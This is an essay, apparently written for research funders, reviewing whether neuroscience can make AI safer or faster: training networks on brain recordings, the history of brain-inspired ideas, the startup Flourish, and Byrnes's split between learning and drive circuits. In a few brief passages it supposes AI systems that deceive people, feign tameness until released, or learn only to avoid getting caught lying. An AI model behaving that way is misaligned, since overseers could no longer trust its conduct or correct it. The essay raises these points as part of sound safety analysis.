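Mineault and colleagues used a simulation to test whether training a network to match brain activity could make it more robust to adversarial attacks. They used adversarial training to produce a small robust network, which stood in for the brain, and then trained student networks on a simple classification task. With the smallest training set, ordinary students classified 45% of attacked examples correctly, while students that also had to match the robust network's internal activity reached 62%. Adversarial training alone reached 68%. Combining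 the two methods added at most one percentage point to that result, a gain they estimate would otherwise take about twice the computing power.

When the researchers repeated the exercise with small colour photographs, the benefit of matching shrank as they added noise to the robust network's activity, and eventually disappeared. Real neurons are very noisy, so a good digital twin might help by supplying a cleaner estimate of their activity. This is probably the best safety argument for building one. Matching also improved the student networks' accuracy on unattacked images, so even here the gain was partly in general performance.

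The simulation is based on the assumption that the brain resembles a robust network whose activity is worth copying. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested that assumption in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*. They designed adversarial images against neurons in the visual systems of primates, and reported that the neurons were about as easy to disturb as the units of adversarially trained networks. Primates see robustly, but if their individual neurons do not respond robustly, the explanation may lie in how later brain areas combine the signals, or in the animal's ability to look again. A network that matched the recordings perfectly might then be no harder to fool than the robust networks engineers already have.

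Two papers from 2024 lowered expectations further. *Limited but consistent gains in adversarial robustness by co-training object recognition models* reports results from classifiers trained together with human EEG, which records electrical activity through the scalp without surgery. *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data* kept the brain-inspired form of training but computed the similarities between images from their pixels, which made the networks more robust without large-scale neural recordings. If the recordings only led researchers to a useful mathematical trick, neuroscience still deserves credit for it, but there's less reason to fund more recordings.

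Human behaviour may be another cheap substitute for brain data. Mineault and colleagues describe an experiment in which people clicked on the parts of a picture they thought important, and researchers trained networks to attend to the same parts. These networks also became harder to fool, and their units came to resemble neurons in the inferotemporal cortex more closely, even though the training used no brain data.

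Robustness is still a problem worth solving. The best-defended classifiers of small images took about as much computing power to train as GPT-3.5, the language model behind the first version of ChatGPT, yet they remain less robust than people. Attackers can also fool language models and the Go program KataGo. Mineault and colleagues conclude that brain data offers a "rather narrow" direct path to robustness, but they are more hopeful that understanding vision will inspire new algorithms. Such an algorithm would be valuable, but it would not improve an AI system's goals, and it would also make vision more reliable in a system with malicious goals.

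### Training language and speech models on human brain data

Researchers would probably have to work with language to affect what an AI system values or how it reasons. Developers now fine-tune language models (train them further) on people's preferences. These preferences reveal little about how people reached them, so a model may learn a shortcut that fails in unfamiliar situations. Brain recordings might capture part of that process. Mineault and colleagues think this would help most when people cannot explain what they are doing or have reason to hide it, as with intuitions about social situations, moral judgments, or flattery.

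For most purposes, however, it is better to ask people what they think than to record their brain activity. Data on speech and other behaviour is much cheaper to collect, and speech conveys more information, at about 39 bits a second. One estimate puts many other kinds of behaviour at no more than 10. In the best results that Mineault and colleagues found, researchers decoded 6.6 to 13.3 bits a second from electrodes inside the brain, and 3.2 to 7.0 from functional MRI (fMRI), which needs an expensive scanner and trained staff.

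A brain decoder would be most valuable when asking people what they think doesn't work, but those are also the cases in which it is hardest to check. Suppose a decoder indicates that a volunteer privately disapproves of an action he has publicly praised. The researchers need some reason to believe the decoder, and their evidence will mostly come from other occasions when people said what they thought or acted on it.

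The experiments so far are much more modest than this. In 2024, Moussa and colleagues fine-tuned three families of speech models on fMRI scans of people listening to stories, a method they called brain-tuning. According to Mineault and colleagues, the models became better at predicting activity in brain areas that process meaning, recognising speech and identifying types of sentence. It isn't obvious that these improvements, though useful for speech recognition, make the models safer.

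The method has developed quickly since then. *BrainWavLM* (2025) fine-tuned a separate copy of a speech model on brain data from each person scanned. On average, the models became 12.5% better at predicting brain activity across the cortex, but noticeably worse at predicting activity in the areas that first process sound. For comparison, training the same speech model to match the internal features of LLaMA, Meta's text model, improved its predictions of brain activity by 11.1%. This was nearly nine-tenths of the gain from brain data, even though a test of predicting brain activity should favour models trained on brain data.

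Later in 2025, another group trained speech models jointly on several people's brain responses to the same stories. *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (2025) reports that the models made better predictions for new stories and for people outside the training set. If that holds up, researchers could pool their data instead of starting again with every volunteer. The models also improved on tasks that involve meaning. "Brain alignment" in the title refers to how closely a model's activity matches the brain's, which is different from alignment in AI safety because a model that predicts brain activity well could still deceive people.

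Functional MRI (fMRI) measures slow changes in blood flow, so a model fine-tuned on it might mainly learn patterns in blood flow. The latest study, *Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (2026), found that such models were also better at predicting electrocorticography (ECoG), which tracks brain activity far more quickly through electrodes on the brain's surface. This is good evidence that fine-tuning captures something about how the brain processes language, but the study does not address how an AI system behaves.

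In the most direct attempt to use brain data for ethics, a study cited by Mineault and colleagues fine-tuned large language models on fMRI data from people making moral decisions and found no benefit. Mineault and colleagues suggest that the study may have had too little data. That's possible, since they think useful training would take tens of hours of recording from each person, and ideally hundreds. But almost any failure could be explained this way, so a funder should ask in advance how much data would count as a fair test.

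In April 2025, Mineault and colleagues wrote that they had yet to see anyone fine-tune a model on brain data in a way directly relevant to AI safety. The speech studies since then do not change that. None of the experiments with brain data described here made a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) safer. The vision studies used small image classifiers, and the later language studies used speech models and evaluated them mostly on how well they predicted brain activity. A grant for this work today would fund the search for a safety benefit that researchers have not yet found.

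### Can researchers copy only the good parts?

Even if the technical problems can be solved, it is not clear that anyone should want an AI system that resembles a human being. People fight wars, favour their own families and political groups, and let others manipulate them. Baldi and Segerie argue in *The parallels between natural and artificial intelligence safety* that human history shows natural intelligence is not safe.

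Mineault and colleagues agree that a naive copy of the brain would reproduce its vices along with its virtues. Copying an admirable person would not guarantee an admirable result, they say, because a copy with different inputs or a wrong physical detail could turn out quite differently, just as identical twins can lead very different lives. They recommend copying selected properties instead, such as robust perception, cooperation, and theory of mind (the ability to work out what others believe and want).

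This reply seems right for perception. Researchers know roughly which brain areas handle vision, and they can record from those areas alone. They can then test the resulting network on altered images, which shows whether it has improved even without a complete theory of vision. There is also no obvious way that better edge detection would make the network cruel.

Cooperation is much harder to separate out. A person's devotion to her family may be admirable, but it may also lead her to cheat strangers for the family's benefit. Different circuits may produce the devotion and the cheating, in which case engineers could copy one without the other, or a single circuit may produce both. The fact that people do both doesn't show which is true, and the podcast experiment suggests that matching a network to brain recordings won't show it either. Theory of mind is even more questionable as a safety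 feature, because someone who knows what you believe and want is better able both to help you and to deceive you.

For social and moral traits, the selective approach seems to need most of the understanding that brain research has yet to produce. Developers could train many brain-like systems and keep the friendly ones, much as breeders produced tame dogs without knowing anything about neural circuits. But breeders could tolerate some misbehaviour, and they did not have to worry that a dog would pretend to be tame until it was released. Developers also already select AI systems by their behaviour, and brain research was supposed to improve on this by giving them a way to know that the right motives lie behind good behaviour. Mineault and colleagues partly agree. They think selection is easiest where researchers can describe what the brain computes, and they call it speculative for detailed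 simulations.

There is also a limit to what researchers could learn from brains, because some of the safeguards on human behaviour lie outside them. Baldi and Segerie observe that nature and human beings have both added layers of defence against dangerous natural intelligence. The human layers include laws and institutions, which work partly because even a very gifted criminal needs accomplices, has to sleep, and can end up in prison. A developer who copied a decent citizen's brain would be copying someone who had always lived with these safeguards, and would have to find out how much of that decency remained without them.

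## Has neuroscience sped up AI, and would it do so without safety funders?

Brain research can speed up AI only if AI developers use what neuroscientists find. They have done so before, but people who know the history well disagree about how much it helped. *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017) traces deep learning and reinforcement learning (learning from rewards by trial and error) to neuroscience. *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2023) calls neuroscience "an essential driver" of AI. *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* (Gershman, 2024) concludes that the brain loosely inspired AI researchers, but that ideas mostly went from AI to neuroscience.

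Most of these people have something at stake. Hassabis and his three co-authors all worked at DeepMind, whose founders saw building intelligent machines and understanding the brain as one project. Many of the 27 people who asked for research money in the 2023 paper run laboratories that could receive it. The 27 also include Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who helped create deep learning and should know where some of its ideas came from. Gershman's doubts deserve some extra weight because his funding comes from a centre that studies brains and machines together.

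### Where five ideas came from

All three papers cite the same few well-known examples. The gaps in this table are approximate because they depend on which publications count as the start and end.

| Idea | Research on brains or behaviour | Use in AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial neurons | McCulloch and Pitts describe the neuron as a logical unit, 1943 | Rosenblatt's learning network, 1958 | 15 years |
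| Convolutional networks | Hubel and Wiesel record from the visual cortex of cats, 1959 | Fukushima's neocognitron, 1980; LeCun's reader of handwritten digits, 1989 | 21–30 years |
| Temporal-difference learning | Sutton and Barto model animal conditioning, 1981 | Sutton's general method, 1988 | 7 years |
| Experience replay | McClelland and colleagues propose two memory systems, 1995 | DeepMind's Atari player, 2015 | 20 years |
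| Attention | Koch and Ullman study shifts of visual attention, 1985 | Networks that "glimpse" parts of an image, 2010; the transformer, 2017 | 25–32 years |

McCulloch and Pitts borrowed from biology the idea of a cell that fires when its inputs pass a threshold, and used logic to study what a network of such cells could compute. Rosenblatt added a way for the network to learn, but networks with many layers remained hard to train until researchers developed backpropagation. This method calculates how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts the connection to reduce the error. It is an application of calculus and was not discovered by recording neurons. Hassabis and colleagues argue, however, that a group of neuroscientists and cognitive scientists first saw what backpropagation meant for intelligence, while most AI researchers were still writing programs that manipulated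 symbols. If so, AI has gained a good deal from people who thought about brains, but less from any particular measurement of a brain.

Convolutional networks, which dominated computer vision for years, are tied much more closely to neural recordings. Hubel and Wiesel found cells that respond to light in one small part of the visual field, and others that pool those responses. Fukushima built a network that alternates between layers of these two kinds, and LeCun and colleagues later trained a similar one with backpropagation. But Gershman points out that these networks contradicted the recordings from the start. In the networks, every unit in a layer detects the same pattern, each in a different place. Hubel and Wiesel's cells varied in shape, and the patches they responded to ranged from 4 to 10 degrees across.

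The unrealistic assumption was useful because it greatly reduced the number of weights a network has to learn. Suppose a layer scans an image of 28 × 28 pixels with a filter of 5 × 5. The filter fits in 24 × 24 = 576 positions. If all the positions share one set of weights, the network has 25 weights to learn, whereas separate weights for each position would come to 14,400. An engineer might have thought of sharing weights without the cat research, because a handwritten 7 is still a 7 when it moves to the left. But Fukushima did start from that research, and nobody knows how much longer it would have taken without it.

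Temporal-difference (TD) learning began with animal behaviour. An animal that has learned that a bell precedes food can also learn to respond to a light that precedes the bell, even if food never directly follows the light. TD learning explains this with one rule. Let *V*(*s*) be the learner's prediction of future reward in situation *s*. When the learner moves from *s* to *s*′ and receives reward *r*, it calculates the error

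δ = *r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*),

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. It then changes *V*(*s*) by a fraction of δ. Once the bell predicts food, *V*(bell) is high. So when the light leads to the bell, δ is positive even though no food has arrived yet, and *V*(light) rises. A program can use the same rule to learn which positions in a board game tend to lead to victory, without waiting for each game to end.

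Hassabis and colleagues consider this history inseparable from research on conditioning. Gershman compares Sutton and Barto's 1981 paper on conditioning with their 1990 chapter. Both relied on largely the same experiments, but only the chapter used TD learning. He argues that if the experiments had strongly inspired the method, Sutton and Barto should have found it in 1981. They found it only after working out the engineering problem. This is good evidence that the data were not enough, but it does not show that Sutton and Barto would have worked on the same problem if they had never thought about animals.

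Neuroscientists did not find the link to the brain until the 1990s, when they discovered that certain dopamine neurons carry a signal resembling δ. *NeuroAI and Beyond* nevertheless lists dopamine among the neuroscience findings that engineers turned into algorithms, though it acknowledges that Sutton and Barto had formalised the signal independently. Hassabis and colleagues also count psychology as neuroscience, so their history includes animal conditioning experiments that required no neurotechnology.

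Experience replay helped DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN) learn to play Atari games from the pixels and the score. Consecutive moments in a game are very similar, and a network that learns from them in order can become unstable. DQN stored some of its experiences and learned from them again later. According to Hassabis and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind and were in a position to know, the method came directly from theories in which the hippocampus quickly records individual events and the neocortex learns slowly from repeated replays. But the computer scientist Long-Ji Lin had already described experience replay in 1992, three years before McClelland and colleagues published their theory. That theory also drew on AI. Its account of the neocortex was inspired by the forerunners of today's deep networks, according to Neuroscience News' *How Insights into Human Learning Can Foster Smarter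 Artificial Intelligence*.

Attention is the most important of the five for current AI, and has the loosest connection to the brain. Human vision concentrates on one region at a time, which saves work. Some early AI systems copied this by choosing a small part of an image to examine at each step. A transformer instead compares each word with the other words in a text and turns the results into weights, which set how much information it takes from each word. For a text of 1,000 words, that can mean up to a million comparisons in a single layer, so a transformer lacks the saving that makes selective attention valuable to an animal. Even Zador and colleagues say only that attention in the brain "loosely inspired" attention in networks.

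### Did the brain save AI researchers time?

Gershman explains this pattern by arguing that recordings do not reveal principles to someone who has no idea what to look for, and that neuroscientists have usually borrowed their theories from other fields. Information theory, for example, gave them models of how the senses compress signals. The competing histories can credit the same work to different fields. Hassabis and colleagues say neuroscience gave AI the idea of retrieving a memory from part of its content, and cite a 1982 paper by John Hopfield. But Hopfield's network is an attractor network, a type of model that Gershman traces to statistical mechanics, a branch of physics.

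The spillover from neuroscience to AI depends less on who gets credit for an idea than on how much later AI researchers would have had it without the brain research. Even an idea loosely based on the brain, or based on a mistake about it, could save them ten years. Brain research probably saved the most time by inspiring the artificial neuron, because so much later work depended on it. It may have saved almost no time on attention, because translation software needed some way to pick out the relevant words regardless of how eyes work.

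Brain research can also save time by showing engineers which of their existing ideas to pursue. If an algorithm performs poorly but neuroscientists find that the brain relies on it, Hassabis and colleagues would see that as a reason to keep working on it. Gershman accepts a weaker version of this argument: he thinks evidence from brains can help researchers choose between algorithms when the usual AI tests do not separate them. A funder who shares all his doubts about neuroscience as a source of inspiration should therefore still expect some spillover, because a public study showing which learning rule the cortex uses could help a company choose among several candidates.

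Citation studies give some support to the sceptics. Frank, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research*, found that industrial laboratories played a growing role and that AI papers had come to rely less on psychology and cognitive science, which overlap with neuroscience but are not the same. Citations also don't capture ideas that engineers pick up from textbooks or colleagues, and Hassabis and colleagues say that AI researchers often use neuroscience without acknowledging it.

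AI's influence on neuroscience is easier to see than the reverse. Saxe, Nelli and Summerfield (2020) describe how machine learning gave neuroscientists new ways to think about what neural circuits compute. The Transmitter's *What are the most-cited neuroscience papers from the past 30 years?* (2025) found that the most-cited papers reflected a surge of AI research within the field. This influence may be uneven, though, since *A Dynamical Cartography of the Epistemic Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence in Neuroscience* (2025) reports that citations to AI-related papers have spread only to a limited extent across neuroscience.

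### What today's models owe to recent neuroscience

The leading language models of 2025 and 2026 are mostly transformers. They consist of artificial neurons, learn by backpropagation, and represent words as lists of numbers, as some brain-inspired models of language did in 1990. Developers then improve them with reinforcement learning. So these models use some ideas from neuroscience and psychology, but those ideas are decades old.

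Recent examples of neuroscience speeding up AI are hard to find, and the people with the most reason to look for them have not produced one. Zador and colleagues concede that neuroscience's contributions to AI are often based on decades-old findings, and that the two fields exchange ideas far less often than they used to. *NeuroAI and Beyond*, published in April 2026, criticizes industry for putting nearly all its investment into transformers trained on fixed datasets. But AI companies keep many details of their best models secret, so they could be using a recent neuroscience finding without outsiders knowing.

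DeepMind (2017) predicted that neuroscience would become "indispensable" for problems such as efficient learning and understanding the physical world. Since then, language models have learned to write software and pass professional examinations without obvious help from new brain research. In an interview with The Transmitter (2024), Kim Stachenfeld, a neuroscientist at DeepMind, was asked whether the company had failed. She laughed and said "I guess", but then said she didn't think so and described neuroscience as one of several directions the company had considered viable. She claimed less for neuroscience than DeepMind had in 2017, though her answer doesn't settle whether the prediction was wrong.

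The clearest recent transfer from neuroscience to AI is TensorStore, a program that Google's connectomics team wrote to manage its enormous brain images. According to Google Research's *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain*, people across machine learning now use it. A funder worried about algorithms might overlook this kind of spillover through tools. TensorStore probably had a small effect on the pace of AI, because engineers who need to store large arrays of numbers will write such software anyway. Google also paid for it without help from safety funders.

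The past may be a poor guide if new kinds of brain data turn out to be more useful than the old ones. Until recently, no one had a complete wiring diagram of even a fly's brain. Neuroscientists can now record from tens of thousands of neurons at once, and switch chosen types of cell on and off to see what they do. More data lets researchers test more of the ideas they already have, though Gershman's objection that they must know what to look for still applies.

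### The gaps that neuroscience might fill

In August 2025, about seventy researchers and programme managers met at an NSF workshop to discuss what neuroscience could still offer AI. *NeuroAI and Beyond*, the resulting paper, identifies three gaps that it says scaling alone is unlikely to close.

One is physical skill. AI systems can pass a bar exam, but no robot can make an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen. The workshop's participants recommend designing a robot's body and controller together, since animals' bodies and brains evolved together. For example, springy parts in a tendon-driven limb store and release energy, so the controller has less to do. The participants also want robots to learn by predicting the results of their own actions, as infants do once they can move around.

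Another gap is learning after release. Developers generally freeze a model when training ends, and giving it documents or a longer text to work from does not permanently change what it knows. Animals keep learning, using several memory systems that work at different speeds and chemical signals such as dopamine that affect when and how much they learn. A brain also has fast, simple controls beneath its slow, flexible ones. For example, when you turn your head, a reflex steadies your gaze within about 10 milliseconds, and the cerebellum gradually recalibrates that reflex if you get new glasses. The participants suggest a similar division for machines, with provably safe controls at the bottom and learned behaviour above.

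The last is efficiency. *NeuroAI and Beyond* puts the electricity used to train a frontier model at about 50 gigawatt-hours, and the power of a human brain at about 20 watts. At that rate, a brain would use 3.5 megawatt-hours in its first 20 years, about 1/14,000 as much. This comparison somewhat overstates the brain's advantage, because it leaves out the evolution that shaped the brain, and because millions of people can use one trained model. Still, brains save energy in ways that most computers don't. They store and process information in the same place, and only about 0.1% of their neurons are active at any moment. Intel's Loihi 2 chip imitates part of this by computing only when a signal arrives.

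The participants think a rough digital twin of the mouse brain is feasible within five years, a primate twin within ten, and a working human twin within twenty. Their long-term efficiency target is a machine that does the work of today's large computing clusters on less than a kilowatt.

They also argue that universities must supply the next big idea, because industry scaled the earlier ones but did not originate them. But two of their own examples came from companies. LeCun built his convolutional network at AT&T Bell Laboratories, and researchers at Google published the transformer. Companies can evidently find new designs, and the workshop's gaps are the sort of problem they would pay to solve. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) mentions the start-up Cartesia, which is pursuing more efficient models with mathematics first developed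 for space navigation.

If neuroscience did fill these gaps, the spillover would be large. A model that learned continually and needed little power would be more capable, and far more groups could afford to build one. The NeuroAI route to safety depends on the same process, since brain-inspired safeguards are useful only if engineers can turn findings about brains into working systems. A funder who dismisses spillover because the historical record is weak should therefore expect less safety benefit from NeuroAI. The reduction should be smaller for projects that would record people's judgments or help researchers think, because these do not require extracting an algorithm from the brain.

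### Flourish

Flourish, a New York company founded in 2025, has recently raised a great deal of money to try this. Its founders are Rob Williams, a former Amazon executive, and Thomas Reardon, who led the development of Internet Explorer before he became a neuroscientist. Reardon also co-founded CTRL-Labs, which Meta bought in 2019 and whose technology now lets users control smart glasses with a wristband.

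In April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (2026) cited unnamed sources saying that Flourish was looking for investors at a $2.5 billion valuation. In June, WIRED reported that it had raised $500 million at that valuation. Jeff Bezos provided about a fifth of the money, and the other investors included Lux Capital, where Reardon is a venture partner, and GV, the venture arm of Google's parent company. Hoodline's *Bezos Bets Big on Secretive SoHo Lab Chasing 50-Watt AI Brain* (2026) describes the funding as committed, so Flourish may not have all of it yet. The sum shows that rich investors are willing to fund the idea, but not that they have tested it carefully. Bezos agreed to invest his first $50 million after a short presentation over Zoom, according to bb.lv's *Владелец 219-миллиардного состояния Безос создает искусственный мозг* (2026),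 a Russian-language account of WIRED's report.

Flourish wants to find what Chowdhry, in *Flourish*, calls the brain's "core algorithm". Its founders believe that the cortex uses a general method of computing that engineers could reproduce in silicon. They plan to look for it with connectomics, using electron microscopes in the company's own laboratory. They are particularly interested in cortical columns, small groups of neurons that many researchers regard as the cortex's basic processing units. If the cortex repeats one circuit many times, a detailed map of a few columns could be much more useful than its size suggests. If columns differ in important ways, or if the method depends on things a map does not show, electron microscopy will not be enough to find it.

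Flourish plans to build a "synthetic AI brain" that runs on at most 50 watts, two and a half times the power a human brain uses. Flourish says that one server-grade graphics chip uses about 30 times as much power as the brain, or roughly 600 watts, so its entire system would have to run on about a twelfth of the power of a single chip. It also promises continual learning, so it is working on two of the NSF workshop's three gaps.

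SiliconANGLE reports that Flourish expects a breakthrough within five years. RBC-Ukraine's *ChatGPT може стати застарілим*, another summary of the WIRED article, says a full counterpart of the human brain is seven to ten years away. Flourish hopes to sell something much sooner. It is developing a memory system modelled on the hippocampus, which would let a model learn while people use it, and is talking to a chipmaker about putting its software on phones.

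It had no results to show in June. The most striking evidence in the coverage is a claim that a fruit fly's neural network proved ten times more efficient than a transformer. A reader can conclude very little from that without knowing what task the two performed and how the researchers measured efficiency. Gershman would probably approve of the power target, though. In a note to *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, he recalls that the directors of a new Harvard institute did not take his advice to limit its computing budget to the wattage of a light bulb if they really wanted brain-inspired AI.

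### Would it happen anyway?

Flourish matters to a safety funder even if it fails, because it shows that other people will pay for brain research in order to build more powerful AI. AE Studio, a company that funds its work on alignment and brain-computer interfaces with income from other business, has answered critics with a similar observation. It says many people are already pushing AI capabilities forward very aggressively with little concern for alignment, so it expects any acceleration from its own research to be negligible. It still wants strict rules about dangerous findings, and says a proposal is not viable if its risks cannot be avoided.

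The funding figures initially seem to support AE Studio. The Foresight Institute's entire grant programme, about $5 million a year as of 2025, is 1% of what Flourish raised. Industry spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, and the proposed map of five mammal brains would cost $30 million a year, or 0.01% of $300 billion.

But share of spending is a bad measure of influence when a smaller funder pays for something a larger one needs. Suppose a company has $100 million to spend on brain maps that cost $50 million each, enough for two. A charity then spends $20 million on a public method that makes maps 100 times cheaper, the saving that Payne predicts for E11 Bio's approach. The company can now afford 200 maps, which would have cost $10 billion at the old price.

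This example is close to the real situation. Flourish plans to buy electron microscopes, whereas E11 Bio's method needs only light microscopes, and companies may already use E11's data and software. But a company with $500 million might invent a similar method itself. If that took two years, the charity would have given it a two-year head start, and the funder should count only those two years as spillover.

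Cheaper mapping is also likely to come from people who have no interest in AI safety. Davi Bock, whose laboratory took 21 million images for the fruit fly connectome, now has a $19 million effort to make connectome technology more widely available and wants to use it across biology, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). Better AI also helps with mapping. In the recent map of a male fly's brain, one AI model repaired the seams between blocks of tissue and another traced the neurons, as IBTimes Australia reported. So a safety funder who stays out of connectomics will probably delay cheaper mapping rather than prevent it.

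Another weakness in AE Studio's argument is that further acceleration can still do harm when a race is already under way. If a grant brings AGI forward by a week, everyone trying to make it safe loses a week. They lose that week even if other companies have already brought the date forward by ten years, and it may matter more then because less time remains. A hundred laboratories that each brought AGI forward by a week could all describe their own contribution as negligible, but together they would bring it forward by about two years.

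A better version of the argument is that if companies reach AGI by giving transformers more data and computing power, new findings about brains may not affect the date at all. This is quite plausible, given how little recent neuroscience has visibly contributed to current models. But it is a claim about what limits AI progress, which can't be inferred from the amount of money in the race. The argument would also fail if scaling stalled, because companies would then be looking for the sort of idea that Flourish hopes to find.

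The same reasoning applies to the benefits. If someone else would make a discovery a year later, a grant brings forward its uses in both safety and capabilities by one year. The exception is when the other discoverer is a company that would keep the discovery secret from outside alignment researchers. In that case, a public project has a large safety benefit and adds less to capabilities than it seems to, although it also gives the discovery to the company's competitors.

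This depends on which circuits the funder pays to study. Flourish has concentrated on the cortex, part of what Byrnes calls the learning subsystem, because it hopes to find a better learning method there. It has much less commercial reason to study the circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem that make a vole care for its young.

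## Is it safer to study the brain's drives than its learning algorithms?

In 2023, Steven Byrnes argued that cheaper brain maps would help AI safety more than they would speed up AI. He was modest about this. Anyone predicting how a technology will affect something as uncertain as AGI can only hope to do better than chance, he wrote, and he knew more about using maps of neural connections than about making them. But he gave a specific reason why a safety funder could support connectomics without mainly helping AI companies. The argument goes as follows:

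1. The brain divides into a learning subsystem, which starts life almost empty, and a steering subsystem, whose mostly innate circuits supply the drives.
2. Anyone who understood the learning subsystem well enough could build AGI. If that happened before anyone understood the steering subsystem, developers would have a powerful learner and no idea how to make it care about people.
3. A wiring map of the cortex mostly records what one animal has learned, and reveals little about how the cortex learns.
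4. A wiring map of the hypothalamus and brainstem records the innate circuits themselves.
5. Cheaper connectomes would therefore teach neuroscientists much more about drives than about learning, which is the right order for safety.

### How drives shape what an animal learns

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and other board games, is a simple example of the division. It receives a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing. Byrnes points out in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* that if programmers swapped the two numbers, the same learning algorithm would become extremely good at losing. He thinks the brain's learning subsystem does the job of the algorithm, and its steering subsystem does the job of the code that assigns the rewards. He places more than 90% of the brain, including the hippocampus and amygdala, in the learning subsystem.

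Nobody knows what the rewards should be for an AGI. If developers penalise it for lying, they can penalise only the lies that are detected, so in practice they are penalising it for getting caught. Byrnes is interested in human drives because they produce compassion at least some of the time. In *Reward Function Design*, he describes human social instincts as apparent proof that a reward function need not produce a ruthless agent.

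Human drives also have to respond to things that evolution could not have foreseen. In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, Adam Marblestone imagines making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires. He would feel ashamed, but no innate circuit can contain the concept of an admired scientist. Byrnes's proposed solution is a set of "thought assessors", groups of neurons that learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. With a spider, the process would work like this:

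1. Something small and dark scuttles towards a child, and an innate circuit makes her flinch.
2. A thought assessor learns to predict the flinch from whatever was active in her brain just before it. Neurons that represent spiders help with the prediction, so their connections to the assessor survive, while irrelevant ones weaken.
3. Later, someone tells her there is a spider on her back. The word activates the same neurons, and the assessor predicts a flinch.
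4. The steering subsystem uses the prediction as one of its inputs when it computes rewards, so she becomes afraid of something she has only heard about.

An innate response to friendly faces might become attached to the learned idea of a friend in the same way. Byrnes suggests there are hundreds or thousands of these assessors. Marblestone considers the details far from validated, but he points to fruit flies, which have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron that signal to different compartments of the learning centre.

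Byrnes cares so much about the order of discovery because he expects little time to correct a mistake. He told Liron Shapira, in *The Man Who Might Solve AI Alignment*, that getting from a prototype AGI to superintelligence might take about 30 person-years of work. A team of thirty could do that in a year, which is too little time to start studying the neuroscience of kindness. He thinks neuroscience is progressing in the wrong order, because nearly all the best researchers with a talent for algorithms study the learning subsystem and are interested in the rest of the brain mainly as a source of reward signals. They ask how a reward changes what the brain has learned, whereas he wants to know how the brain computes the reward. The cortex is probably also easier to understand, because it repeats similar circuits many times. These are good reasons to think an extra grant would make more difference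 if it went to research on the steering subsystem, but also to expect researchers to understand the cortex first anyway.

### What a wiring map records

An analogy with an artificial network helps explain Byrnes's claim about the cortex. Suppose a program learns to predict house prices from floor area and settles on £3,000 per square metre. Its file will contain the number 3,000, which depends on the houses in the training data. The program could have reached that number by solving one equation or by making thousands of small corrections, and the file would look the same. A language model's file holds billions of such numbers, which contain much of what the model has learned but not the program that trained it.

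Similarly, a map of a mouse's visual cortex would mostly reflect what that mouse had seen. Neuroscientists also already know a lot about the cortex. Byrnes guesses that there are hundreds of thousands of papers on its structure, and by 2023 there was a wiring map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. He therefore expects more maps to add little to what neuroscientists know about the cortex's learning algorithm.

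An innate circuit is more like the wiring of a thermostat. If one group of cells responds to cold and excites another group that causes shivering, the connection between them is a large part of the rule for when to shiver. Byrnes believes that the hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of such circuits, each with its own design. Researchers have mostly neglected them except where they had a medical reason to look, such as obesity, which led them to study hunger circuits closely.

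In *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also noted that researchers can read every weight in a language model and still can't really explain why it is intelligent, so he asked why a connectome would reveal how the brain learns. Marblestone replied that he thinks of a connectome as a huge number of extra constraints on neuroscientists' existing theories. It could help them decide whether the cortex uses something like backpropagation, and whether a connection changes only in response to nearby activity. They still don't know, for instance, whether the prefrontal cortex connects to the areas for hearing the same way it connects to the areas for vision.

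Marblestone's answer weakens Byrnes's case. A file of weights shows how many layers a network has and how they connect, so an engineer who had never seen a transformer could learn a good deal about its design from its weights. A cortical map would similarly contain information about architecture, which has been valuable to AI companies. The map could also help researchers choose between learning algorithms they had already thought of, as Gershman argued about brain evidence in general. Several maps would reveal more than a single map, especially if the animals differed in age or training, because researchers could see how the connections had changed.

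Byrnes partly answers this in *“Intro to brain-like-AGI safety” series just finished*, where he says that understanding the brain well enough to build brain-like AGI is much easier than understanding it fully. He compares the easier task to training a convolutional network, which doesn't require knowing what each connection does. By this reasoning, AGI developers don't need a detailed map of the brain's connections. But if they need only a few facts about how the cortex learns, a map that supplied one of those facts could speed them up a lot. Byrnes's claim seems reasonable for a map of a single adult brain, but less so for a large programme of comparative mapping.

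### Where the brain's cell types are

The best recent evidence for the division comes from counting types of neuron. Researchers can now measure which genes are active in each of millions of cells, group similar cells, and locate each group in the brain. By 2023 several teams had done this for the whole mouse brain and found thousands of types. The variety was greatest deep in the brain, in places such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, even though the cortex and cerebellum have far more neurons. Many neuroscientists had expected the cortex to be especially varied, and one had estimated that it might contain as many as 1,000 types.

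Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, explain this with Byrnes's two subsystems. They propose that the number of cell types in a region, *T*, depends on its number of neurons, *N*, according to a power law:

*T* ∝ *N*ᵏ,

where *k* is below 1 in the learning subsystem and above 1 in the steering subsystem. To illustrate with invented values, suppose *k* is 0.2 in one and 1.2 in the other. A learning region with ten times as many neurons as another would have only about 1.6 times as many types, while a steering region with ten times as many neurons would have about 16 times as many.

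Chen and Macosko infer that the learning subsystem grows by copying the same kinds of cell, which can learn to process faces or music depending on their inputs. Engineers similarly make a neural network more capable by adding layers of the same design. Growth by copying could explain how the human cortex became twice the size of a chimpanzee's in only 6 million years. The steering subsystem, by contrast, has to handle many separate problems, each with its own rules. To control swallowing, for example, it must contract dozens of muscles in the right order and coordinate them with breathing so that food does not enter the airway. Chen and Macosko compare this to the software companies write to handle tax codes.

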